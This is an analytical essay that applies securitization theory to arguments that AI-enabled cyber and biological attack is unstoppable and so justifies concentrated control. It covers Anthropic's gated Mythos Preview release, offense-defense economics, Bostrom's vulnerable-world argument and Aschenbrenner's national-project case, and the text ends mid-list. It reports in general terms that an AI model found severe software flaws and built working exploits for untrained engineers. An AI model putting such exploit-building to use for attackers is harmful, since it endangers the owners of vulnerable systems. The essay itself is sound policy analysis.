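# Securitization theory and the political uses of claims that AI attack is unstoppable

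## The claim that AI attack cannot be stopped, and what follows from it

Securitization theory, a part of international relations scholarship, studies how an issue comes to be seen as a threat to survival and how this leads people to accept measures they would normally refuse. Some governments, companies and writers hold that AI makes attacks, especially cyberattacks and biological attacks, so cheap that no defense can keep up. They conclude that only a few trusted organizations should hold the most capable systems. The theory can help explain why an audience accepts this conclusion, but it can't establish whether the danger is real. That has to be judged from costs, tests and the record of actual attacks.

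A case from 2026 shows a mild form of the reasoning. On 7 April the AI company Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of severe flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access for defensive work to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, company researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later wrote that one of the main reasons for holding the model back was its skill at building exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. In June the company began extending access to about 150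 more organizations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Anthropic did not claim that attack is unstoppable. It wrote that the cost, effort and expertise needed to find and exploit flaws had fallen steeply, and that similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely. But it also expected the same abilities to help defenders, and hoped to give them a "durable advantage". It was arguing for a head start for defenders, and its eventual goal was to deploy such models safely at scale.

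### Four premises and a conclusion

The stronger argument goes well past what Anthropic wrote. It runs like this:

1. AI makes attack cheap, in money, time and skill.
2. Defense cannot catch up.
3. Many people would misuse the ability to attack if they had it.
4. Restricting access to the most capable systems keeps that ability from them.

Therefore a few must control those systems.

The conclusion is that there should be concentrated control, in which a few companies or state bodies decide who may build, hold or use the most capable AI systems. Project Glasswing is a small and partial example, in which one company chose who could use one model.

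For software, there is good evidence that AI reduces the skill and effort an attack takes. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find flaws that would let them run code on someone else's machine, and had a complete exploit the next morning. Anthropic is describing its own product and staff, and engineers at an AI company are not typical amateurs. Still, the model worked unattended for one night on a task that used to need a specialist.

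The premise about misuse is a claim about how people will behave, so no test of a model can confirm it. Tests can show what a criminal could do with the model, but not how many criminals would want to do it, or whether they would bother when stolen passwords already work well.

The claim that restricting access cannot stop AI attack can be judged only if it specifies a period of time. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, supported the gated release but concluded only that "Glasswing buys us time." It expected states to build equally capable models eventually. It also expected some of the capabilities to reach open-weight models, whose parameters are public, so anyone with enough computing power can run and alter them.

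The argument's two premises, that access can be restricted and that defense cannot catch up, are also in tension. If restriction works for two years, the trusted few can spend that time finding and repairing flaws with tools that attackers lack, which makes it less plausible that defense cannot catch up. If defense really can never catch up, a single theft, leak, or comparable model published by a rival developer would defeat the restriction, so it would have to be total and permanent to be of much use. Both premises can be true only if access control is close to perfect and the head start it provides is close to useless. An advocate of permanent control has to defend both of those claims together, which is much harder than defending either one.

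### What it means for attack to have the advantage

The terms "offense-defense balance" and "offense dominance" come from the study of war. The offense-defense balance is the ratio of what an attacker must spend to succeed to what a defender must spend to prevent it. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined it for armies as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Offense dominance means that attacking costs much less than defending, so defenders with comparable resources usually lose. The ratio interested scholars because it seemed to affect whether wars break out. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argued that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing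 Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to AI, with society as a whole in place of the defending state.

A small example shows what the ratio does and does not settle. Suppose that every dollar of attack takes three dollars of defense to offset. The balance is one to three, and offense has the advantage. If attacker and defender have $1 million each, the defender needs $3 million, has a third of that, and loses. Now give the defender $10 million. It spends $3 million, stops the attack and has $7 million left over. In general, let A be the attacker's budget, D the defender's, and k the number of defense dollars that offset one dollar of attack. The defender holds whenever

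D ≥ k × A.

A defender with ten times the attacker's budget therefore holds until k rises above 10. Offense can have a clear advantage while a rich defender still wins every time. A large bank facing a small criminal gang is roughly in this position, but a rural hospital facing the same gang lacks the bank's budget advantage.

The sum leaves out how the defender's money is spread. If the $10 million has to protect ten separate systems equally, each gets $1 million, and the attacker can spend its whole $1 million on one of them and win. Corsi and colleagues make a related argument that attack is often easier because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination and planning than defending everything. But if all ten systems run the same software and a single repair fixes the flaw in all of them, the defender pays only once and loses little by having to protect ten systems.

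Similarly, the effect of adding attackers depends on whether the defender has to answer each one separately. If it must spend $3 million to answer each $1 million attacker, its $10 million covers only three. But if they are all trying the same flaw, and one repair shuts them all out, the defender is as safe from four thousand attackers as from four.

Cheap attack is different from offense dominance. Suppose an attack costs $30,000 and takes $90,000 to offset, and AI then makes both sides ten times more efficient. The attack now costs $3,000 and the defense $9,000, so attack is much cheaper but defense still costs three times as much. More people can afford to attack, and whether that hurts the defender depends on how far the same defense works against many attackers. A speaker who argues from "AI makes attack cheap" to "defense cannot catch up" has to show that AI lowers the attacker's costs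 by a larger factor than the defender's.

A single AI system can also favor offense in one domain and defense in another, as Corsi and colleagues point out. A software company can send a patch to a million machines in a day, but a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics. Evidence about hacking is therefore weak evidence about biological attack, whether it favors offense or defense, and a speaker who moves from one to the other needs a separate argument.

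### How strong a claim?

People who warn about AI attack often run together three claims of very different strength:

- Attackers have an edge now. At today's prices k is above 1, or defenders are too slow to use the money they have.
- Attackers will keep an edge. The advantage survives after defenders have adopted the same tools and changed how they work.
- No defense is possible. No budget that a defender could actually raise would be enough.

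There is a reasonable case that attackers have an edge now, and much of it rests on how slowly organizations act. When a software maker publishes a repair, or patch, the user still has to install it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a 2024 survey with 150 respondents on the computers that run industrial plants and infrastructure. Only 15% of organizations applied patches monthly or more often. When asked about obstacles, 48% named a shortage of staff or expertise and 47% named worries about stopping operations. CyberScoop described a similar problem in large organizations generally, where old equipment piles up and every change has to pass through layers of approval that attackers don't need.

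Those figures are weak evidence that no defense is possible. An organization that patches once a quarter has a defense but applies it slowly. More staff, or equipment that can be updated without a shutdown, would help it patch faster, and neither requires a scientific advance.

Carlini and colleagues predict that attackers will not keep their edge. They compare language models with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input to see what makes it crash. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people feared that attackers would use them to find flaws faster. Attackers did, but developers now routinely use fuzzing to protect widely used software. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same path "eventually", after a rough transition in which attackers could come out ahead if AI companies release models carelessly. A single precedent from computer security is weak support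 for this, and the company making the prediction sells language models. Still, the developer with the most alarming model of that spring was asserting only the weakest of the three claims and rejecting the other two.

Theory gives some reason to think that the balance can shift with the level of effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, used contest success functions, formulas that turn each side's investment into a chance of winning. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws, growing investment favors offense when investment is low and defense when it is high. For software, the intuition is that a program has a limited number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough finds most of them and leaves little for an attacker's extra effort to turn up. If that is right, the fixed k in the example above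 is a simplification, and an early edge is weak evidence of who will have the edge later.

How much control a speaker can justify also depends on which of the three claims they make. If attackers have an edge now, that supports giving defenders a temporary head start. A lasting edge supports permanently higher spending on defense, and perhaps lasting limits on some tools. Keeping the technology out of most hands is the sole protection only if no defense is possible. Someone who asks for permanent control therefore has to show much more than a current edge.

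### Three ways a threat claim can fail

A claim about a threat can be false. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which gathers the public evidence on the AI model Mythos Preview, reports that earlier models were already very good at finding software flaws. This counts against the claim, if someone had made it in April 2026, that no earlier AI could find serious flaws in well-tested software. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program, had reportedly run several AI scanners over their code before they tried Mythos Preview. The new model then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

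Probably more often, a claim goes beyond the evidence without being plainly wrong. Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on its index of cyber benchmarks. It was less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. Severe flaws recorded by 21 notable organizations ran 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search for flaws, so some of the rise may reflect how much its partners searched rather than a better model. There was even less evidence for the broadest version of the claim, that the model could break into anything. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that researchers who tested the model could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended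 systems. It could attack a small, poorly defended one once someone had given it access.

The claim may also be true without justifying the proposed measure. Epoch AI concluded that if abilities like these became widely available, organizations would have to patch much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks. That conclusion supports faster patching at least as much as it supports restricted access. Restricting access also slows the spread of defensive uses, as Corsi and colleagues note. A hospital that is not among the partners, for example, cannot use these abilities to scan its own systems. A speaker who argues from a true claim about attack to concentrated control still has to show that control would reduce the harm, that it would do so better than the alternatives, and that the gain justifies the power it gives to a few.

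Scholars call some of this threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as greater, nearer or more certain than the available evidence warrants. The volume *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, which grew out of the dispute over the invasion of Iraq, defines it more narrowly as an attempt by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". Its introduction concedes that several of the contributors find this definition imperfect. One difficulty is that somebody has to decide whose analysis is disinterested. Carnegie Endowment (2025) separates inflation in the strict sense, where speakers exaggerate beyond what they believe in order to persuade, from honest misjudgment and from fear that spreads through a population without elites promoting it.

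The wider definition does not require proof of motive, since a sincere engineer can inflate a threat and a company with a product to sell can describe one accurately. The definition covers false claims and claims that go beyond their evidence, but not true claims used to support the wrong remedy. Checking the facts about the threat will not expose that mistake.

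## Securitization theory: how declaring a threat licenses emergency measures

In the late 1980s, researchers in Copenhagen, among them Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan, began studying why people accept drastic remedies for a threat, which checking the facts about the threat does not explain. Other scholars came to call them the Copenhagen School. They borrowed an idea from the British philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that people use some sentences to do things rather than describe them. Saying "I promise," for example, makes a promise. Such an act can fail, as when someone offers a bet and nobody takes it, but it makes little sense to ask whether it is true.

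Wæver thought the word "security" worked in much the same way. He argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that when a representative of the state calls something a security problem, the speaker claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. People in power can therefore try to gain control of an issue by calling it a matter of security. He saw no easy way to prevent this, because the elites who claim the right also ultimately decide how far it extends.

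### The parts of a securitization

Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard version of the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. A speaker claims that something threatens the survival of a referent object, such as a state, a culture or humanity. The speaker addresses an audience, the people whose acceptance the claim needs, and asks for extraordinary measures, which break or suspend the rules that normally bind those who take them.

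Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that securitization theory keeps the traditional view that security concerns survival, but allows the threat to come from any of five sectors: military, political, economic, societal or environmental. The theory also sorts public issues by how governments handle them. A government leaves a non-politicized issue alone, while it debates a politicized one and spends money on it through the usual procedures. Once an issue is securitized, the people in charge can bypass those procedures.

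The argument that unstoppable AI attacks justify concentrated control has all of these parts. The speaker may be a government, a company or a writer, the referent object may be a state or humanity, and the measure is a rule about who may build or hold the technology. Whether the measure is extraordinary depends on which rules it breaks. Anthropic broke none when it kept Mythos Preview from the public, because a company may normally choose its customers. A legislature that passes a strict licensing law after its usual debates is also acting within ordinary politics. A government that seized a developer's models without legal authority would be taking an extraordinary measure.

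### When a move succeeds

A speaker who presents something as a threat to survival and asks for emergency measures has made a securitizing move. The move becomes a securitization only if the audience accepts it. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde set a fairly low threshold for this in a passage quoted in *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016). The claim has to resonate enough that someone could now justify emergency measures, but nobody has to take them. A government can therefore securitize an issue by winning acceptance for a power it never uses.

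A speech alone is therefore evidence only of a securitizing move. To show that securitization took place, a researcher needs evidence about the audience, such as a vote, a survey or a change in what people tolerate. Some researchers have used policy change as the sign of securitization, but Balzacq and colleagues point out that policies change by degrees, and it is unclear how large a change should count.

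The 1998 book lists three conditions that make success more likely, which Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, sets out and criticizes:

- The speaker follows the familiar plot of a security claim, in which survival is at stake, delay would be fatal and there is still a way out.
- The speaker has a position of authority with the audience.
- The alleged threat has features that make the claim easier to believe. Tanks at a border help, because people already associate tanks with invasion.

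The claim that no defense is possible suits the first condition especially well, because it makes emergency control look like the only way out.

### An example: Eastern Europe before and after 1989

Wæver worked out his account on the communist states of Eastern Europe. Their governments had little legitimacy at home, so they feared pressure from below and treated almost any contact between their citizens and the West as dangerous. A typical securitization there went roughly like this:

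1. Something happened that the ruling party did not want, such as a wave of strikes or a demand for freer contact with the West.
2. Party leaders declared that it endangered the socialist order itself. The dispute was then no longer about wages or travel permits, and any concession looked like surrender.
3. The leaders needed the party's inner circle and the security forces to accept this. The wider public had little say.
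4. With that support, they could use the police and the army, and in the last resort call on Soviet tanks.

Poland in December 1981 fits the pattern. General Wojciech Jaruzelski told the country on television that it stood at the edge of an abyss, and announced martial law. The authorities interned thousands of activists from Solidarity, the independent trade union. The Council of State issued the martial law decree while parliament was in session, although the constitution allowed it to issue decrees only between sessions.

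In 1989 the same kind of appeal stopped working. According to Wæver, economic failure contributed, but these governments had lacked legitimacy for decades. The new factor was that the elites had stopped believing in themselves. Earlier crises had ended when a new leader called for the restoration of order and the inner circle rallied, but this time nobody wanted to issue that call. Wæver describes this as the failure of a speech act. It shows that a securitizing move is risky, because a leader who stakes the whole order on one dispute can lose it.

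He also admits that in early 1989 he wrote about how such acts can fail but did not see what this implied for Eastern Europe. He could describe the collapse well with the theory afterwards, but it had not helped him predict it.

### Desecuritization

Desecuritization means returning an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary bargaining and law. Western supporters of détente, the easing of relations between the two blocs, had pursued it since the 1970s. They tried to reassure the Eastern governments that their survival was not in question, which removed some of the excuses for repression. Wæver reads much of the long negotiation over human rights as an argument about which contacts a government could treat as a security matter and which it had to tolerate as normal. He thinks this softened the Eastern regimes and helped make 1989 possible, though he does not claim it caused the collapse.

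Wæver wanted "less security, more politics", partly because the security label gives more power to people who already have it. He gave other reasons when he discussed the environment, which activists and officials were starting to describe as a security issue because the word mobilizes people. He agreed that the label added urgency but thought the drawbacks outweighed this benefit. Talk of security makes people think of an outside enemy and a state that defends against it. This draws attention away from a country's own pollution and toward central agencies, which may be badly placed to deal with a problem caused by millions of producers and consumers. He was drawn to Buzan's alternative of treating the environment as an economic matter and making people count the damage in their costs.

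Only some of this carries over to AI attack. The picture of threat and defense fits AI attack better than it fits pollution, because an attacker means harm and pollution is mostly unintended. The point about central agencies is harder to dismiss, at least for software, because thousands of companies and volunteers maintain the programs that attackers target, and each has to repair its own flaws.

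Wæver's preference was never absolute, and in 1998 he and his co-authors accepted that a speaker may sometimes be right to securitize. Ordinary bargaining is slow, and a society that insists on it when a danger is real and close may act too late.

### Humanity as the referent object

States can easily cast each other as threats, and their own citizens are a ready audience for such claims. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver used the term macrosecuritization for cases where the referent object, the thing said to need protection, is something above the state, such as humanity or a civilization. The Cold War is the standard example. Each side claimed to defend a way of life meant for the whole world, and people interpreted many smaller conflicts in terms of that larger one.

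The audience is the weak point when the threat is said to be to humanity, because no legislature votes on humanity's behalf. Wæver noticed this problem with societies in 1995, writing that society "never speaks, it is only there to be spoken for". The problem is worse for humanity, because any government or company can claim to speak for it and no institution has the standing to object.

The political scientist Nathan Sears argued in *Existential security* (2020) that security policy should aim to ensure the survival of humankind, because people can now cause the collapse of civilization or even human extinction. He argued that national security serves this aim badly and could make such dangers worse.

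His later work, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), examines why states so often fail to treat threats to humanity as emergencies. He argues that success depends on agreement among the great powers, which their rivalry undermines. Each government sees the danger as a risk to its own nation, or as an advantage that a rival might gain. It then acts to protect the nation, sometimes by building more of what endangers everyone. He includes the failure to bring atomic energy under international control after 1945 as one case. On this account, a failure to act shows little about how real the danger is, because states may fail to act together even when all of them believe in it.

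Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, worry that if the attempt succeeds, somebody would have to decide what counts as humanity, what threatens it and what it needs, and that the most powerful states would probably make those decisions. They fear "the practices of a global security elite" working through existing hierarchies. They also object to treating risks as if they were threats. A threat is direct and looming, and it can pass, whereas a risk is a condition that might later lead to harm and may never go away, so emergency powers against a risk have no natural end.

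That objection matters for AI because a criminal group with a working exploit is a threat, while the possible spread of capable models is a risk that will last as long as people know how to build them. Hobson and Corry warn about such a global elite but don't show that one has formed. They also credit Sears with asking a question that others had avoided.

The two concerns are more compatible than they seem, because even if the great powers cannot agree, a single state can use the language of human survival to defend measures that mainly serve itself. An audience hearing such an appeal would then have to ask which national interests the measure protects.

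### How people talk about cybersecurity

The theory's most useful application to computer attacks predates today's AI systems. Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, treated cybersecurity as a distinct sector and argued that threats to networks and individuals gain political weight when speakers connect them to the state, society, the nation or the economy. A stolen password, normally a nuisance, becomes a national matter once someone presents it as the first step toward a blackout. They tested the framework on the 2007 attacks against public and commercial websites in Estonia and identified three habits of speech.

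Speakers describe cascading disasters, in which one breach takes down the power grid, then the banks, then public order. Hansen and Nissenbaum call this hypersecuritization and point out that no such catastrophe had happened when they wrote. Buzan had earlier used the word for a tendency to exaggerate threats, but Hansen and Nissenbaum dropped exaggeration from the definition because calling a threat exaggerated requires knowing its real size. The Mercatus Center's *Beyond Cyber-Doom* is less cautious. It describes such scenarios as a rhetorical tactic for motivating a response and examines how realistic they are.

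Speakers also appeal to everyday experience, such as the suspicious emails or fraudulent card charges that almost everyone has had. This makes people more willing to follow security rules. It also makes a larger disaster, such as a national blackout, easier to imagine, because the first step in the story has already happened to them. But a fraudulent charge is very little evidence of how likely a blackout is.

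The third habit, which Hansen and Nissenbaum call technification, is to present the issue as one that only technical experts can understand. They do not deny that the knowledge is real. Most legislators can't judge whether an exploit would work, and it is sensible for them to ask an engineer. But the engineer's authority tends to extend from technical questions, such as whether a model can break into a given system, to political ones, such as how much risk a society should accept and which companies it should trust with the model. Skill in computer security gives nobody a special right to answer those political questions. When a speaker presents the answers to both kinds of question as one technical finding, anyone who disputes the political answers looks like an amateur disputing the engineering.

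Secrecy is often justified, but it makes claims about AI attack harder to check. A researcher who has found an unrepaired flaw should not publish the details, since attackers would use them. Outsiders then have to take the researcher's word for how serious the flaw is. The maintainers of curl, by contrast, could judge Mythos Preview's reports on their code for themselves, because they had access to the reports and knew the program better than anyone. Most audiences have neither such access nor independent expertise.

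### Objections to the theory

Critics most often complain that the Copenhagen School never said clearly who the audience is. Thierry Balzacq argued in *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005) that success depends on the audience, the context and the relative power of speaker and listener, all of which the original account had barely developed. Stritzel asks what acceptance could mean when the speaker is a dictator. As the Polish example shows, people who stay at home under a curfew may have been persuaded, or they may be afraid. Wæver has conceded that "audience" needs a better definition.

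One workable repair is to look for what Balzacq and colleagues call the enabling audience, the one that gives the speaker the power to act. They also separate moral support from a formal mandate, since a leader may have one without the other. In 2003, for example, Tony Blair won Parliament's vote for the invasion of Iraq without winning over public opinion. These distinctions make the theory easier to test in a democracy, but they help less when nobody votes, as when a company alone decides who may use its model.

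Scholars also dispute whether speech matters as much as securitization theorists suppose. Didier Bigo, the best-known member of what some call the Paris School, studies police officers, border guards and intelligence officials. In his view, they turn things into security problems through daily routine, using databases, checks and shared habits of thought, often without any dramatic speech. Migration came to be treated as a security problem alongside terrorism and drug trafficking partly because the same professionals dealt with all three. Emergency powers may not look exceptional, either. For example, ordinary laws authorize the airport waiting zones where states hold some arriving travelers.

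This is a serious objection, and Balzacq and colleagues largely accept it. They report that many researchers now study speech and practice together. Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, still defends the original approach. He argues that researchers using it can account for context without giving up the idea that speech changes things, and that it keeps speakers responsible for what they say. That is an advantage, since no particular person is responsible for a routine. But a researcher who reads only speeches will miss controls that officials or companies set up quietly.

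Lene Hansen raised a different problem in *The Little Mermaid's Silent Security Dilemma* (2000). If security begins when someone speaks, then under the theory, people who can't safely speak have no security problem. Her example was women at risk of honor killing in Pakistan, who could put themselves in greater danger by asking for protection.

Defenders can answer that the 1998 book already treats some people as better placed than others to speak about security, so a researcher can study who goes unheard. This is only a partial answer, because a method that works from public statements provides little evidence about those people. The recorded moves will always favor the threats that powerful people chose to talk about.

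### Whether the threat is real

Suppose two governments each warn of an enemy missile program and ask for emergency powers, but only one of the programs exists. If both audiences accept the warnings, the theory describes the two cases in the same way. The Copenhagen School intended this. Stritzel traces it to Austin, who asked whether a promise or a bet succeeded, not whether it was true. Wæver later wrote, in a passage quoted in E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*, that security is a quality of how people handle a threat, not of the threat itself.

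Securitization theory leaves open whether a threat is real. When politicians present immigrants as a threat to national identity, a researcher who has to judge the danger must either tell frightened people that they are mistaken or help spread the alarm. Wæver wanted to be able to study how the claim works without doing either. But leaving the question open also limits what the theory can prove. Showing that a warning about AI attack is a securitizing move does not refute the warning, and an audience's acceptance does not confirm it.

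The political theorist Rita Floyd wanted to be able to say when securitization is right. In *The Morality of Security* (2019) she adapted the tradition of just war theory, which sets conditions for when a state may fight. To begin a securitization justly, in her account:

1. There must be an objective existential threat, one likely enough to endanger the survival or essential character of the referent object.
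2. The referent object must deserve protection, which for a political order depends on whether it meets basic human needs.
3. The speaker must sincerely intend to protect it.
4. The expected good must outweigh the expected harm.
5. Securitization must have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives.

She adds conditions for how to carry out the measures, including respect for certain human rights, and for ending them once the threat has passed.

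An audience's belief cannot meet the first condition, which brings back the question Wæver had set aside. Someone has to examine the evidence and decide how likely the harm is. A critic from the Copenhagen School would reply, correctly, that this person is one more speaker with interests and a claim to authority. That is a reason to examine the evidence in public and let rivals check it. But some assessments are still better than others, and a legislature deciding whether to grant emergency powers has to make one.

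Even a real threat and a sincere speaker would not be enough to justify concentrated control. Floyd's fifth condition rules it out if faster patching would protect people just as well and do less harm.

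## The strongest arguments from unstoppable attack to concentrated control

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is only partly about AI, but it makes the most careful argument that milder measures would fail. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has not drawn one yet, and he credits luck rather than care.

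### If anyone could destroy a city

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

In this "easy nukes" story, Szilard can persuade other physicists to keep quiet only by telling them the secret. If the American government bans physics research, students guess the reason, an employee leaks it, or a foreign scientist works it out independently. Officials can try to confiscate glass and batteries, but people hide some and overlook the rest. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, many cities are destroyed, and the survivors live with informers, police raids and summary execution for possessing the wrong materials.

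He hypothesizes that some level of technology makes devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

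For attacks by individuals and small groups, the argument runs like this:

1. Invention may produce a weapon that is very destructive and easy to make.
2. No affordable defense can prevent the damage once someone uses it.
3. In a large population some people will use it, and punishment will not deter them.
4. Secrecy and limits on materials will not keep it from all of these people.
5. Therefore states need surveillance that can catch almost anyone preparing an attack, and a global authority that can make every state maintain it.

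The argument's second step is offense dominance. Bostrom accepts that the danger ends if someone develops an affordable protection, so the argument depends on offense dominance.

The third step is hard to dispute. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence, which means more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If only one person in a thousand could build the weapon, and skill were unrelated to motive, about eight would remain. The damage they could do depends on the weapon. Bostrom imagines a semi-skilled team of five working for a year. Most cities would probably survive if the team produced one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, but civilization would probably fall within a few years if it produced a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release. He notes that today's cyberattacks are far less destructive than nuclear weapons, so his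 argument applies much better to biology than to hacking.

Bostrom also argues that control has to be nearly complete before it helps much. Suppose 100,000 people would use a new weapon, and the number of attacks needed to devastate civilization is unknown but lies between one and 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of attackers then prevents devastation only if the true number is between 50,000 and 100,000, which has a probability of about 6%. Bostrom's own estimate is that halving would reduce the risk by 5% or 10%. Under the same assumptions, keeping the weapon from 99.9% of the attackers would cut the risk by 60%.

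To show what near-complete control might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Software analyzes the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output in total. He also argues that waiting for a clear danger before building it may not work, because the warning could come only hours or days ahead and the system would take years to build.

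In the easy nukes story, restricting access to the materials fails because glass and metal are everywhere, so the state has to watch people instead. Real nuclear weapons have been easier to contain because they need scarce material. Whether AI resembles the imaginary bomb or the real one depends on how much scarce hardware a dangerous model needs.

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and pointed to the downsides of relying too much on governance. Bostrom himself considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government guided by a bad ideology might permanently end political progress. Even an unused system would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent bodies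 to consent before such a system can operate, but does not claim that this would work in practice.

He concludes only that the hypothesis gives one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that other reasons might outweigh it. Anyone who cites the paper as proof that such powers are justified leaves out its main qualification.

### If a short lead decides wars

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, worries more about states than about lone attackers. His 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* is about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", he expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

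Aschenbrenner's example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he credits the American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and could even let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

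*IV. The Project*, a later chapter of Situational Awareness, turns to who should run the technology. Together the two chapters make this argument:

1. Whoever leads in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage.
2. China can compete, especially by stealing American models and methods.
3. Private companies cannot keep out a determined state's spies, and no chief executive should command a weapon this powerful.
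4. A treaty would not hold, because each side could gain too much by breaking it.
5. Therefore the American government must lead a joint project with the main AI companies, and democracies must keep their lead.

He does not insist on nationalization. The companies might work for the government as defense contractors do, and he expects private firms to develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period has passed.

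Offense dominance matters to the first and fourth steps in an unusual way, because the leader wins by having better technology. Attack need not be easier than defense when both sides have the same tools. Aschenbrenner also expects the leader to defend itself, for instance by securing its infrastructure against hackers and building large numbers of missile interceptors. He even hopes superintelligence could stabilize the offense-defense balance in biology.

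He also fears that North Korea could use superintelligence to develop new biological weapons and threaten other countries with them. Even with a two-year lead, the United States would still be vulnerable to those weapons unless it could use that time to build a defense. So the claim that attack is unstoppable supports his call for tight secrecy but weakens his case for relying on a lead.

The third step is his strongest. It is hard to see why a company chief should have powers that democracies give only to elected governments, and Aschenbrenner notes that AI companies' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time they were tested. He trusts the American state because courts, laws and generals who would refuse illegal orders have long restrained it.

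But he also writes that a dictator with a perfectly obedient robotic army and police would no longer have to fear a coup or a popular revolt. An elected president with the same machines would have fewer generals who could refuse an order. Superintelligence would therefore weaken one of the safeguards he relies on. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which examines what a national project would require, warns that traditional checks and balances were not designed for such a concentration of power. It calls for both robust oversight and speed, which can conflict.

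Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive". Critics who use securitization theory argue that such a description can help produce what it describes. If officials in Washington and Beijing both read that a race is inevitable and that a few months could decide it, each side has a reason to speed up. The critics draw on Nathan Sears's finding that appeals to national survival tend to crowd out efforts to protect humanity as a whole. Historians have similarly argued that European armies' faith in attack before 1914 may have helped bring about the war.

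A defender can reply that describing a rivalry does not cause it. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, well before the essays appeared. That is a good answer to the charge that Aschenbrenner created the rivalry, but not to the charge that he made it worse. Officials who read a forecast about their own decisions may act on it, especially when the author also calls the project "the only sane one". To show this, the critics would need evidence that officials acted differently because of the essays. Even if they had that evidence, the rivalry could still be as dangerous as he says.

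*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* judges his dated predictions more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where commercial deals and looser export controls departed from the security response he expected. This is only modest evidence against the claim that the project is inevitable, because he expected it to be underway by some point between late 2026 and 2028, and that period has barely begun.

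### If terrorists could do what only states can do now

A government monopoly would be dangerous in itself, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that satellites would easily spot a giant American project and that China would not wait for it to succeed. They expect the great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that seems to aim at dominance.

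Terrorists are harder to deter, so the three authors want to limit what terrorists can do:

1. People should share a technology widely if it favors defense, and restrict it if it favors offense and could cause catastrophic harm.
2. In biology and in attacks on critical infrastructure, AI favors offense.
3. The harm in both areas could be catastrophic.
4. States and companies can keep the necessary chips and models away from terrorists and small rogue states.
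5. Therefore they should do so.

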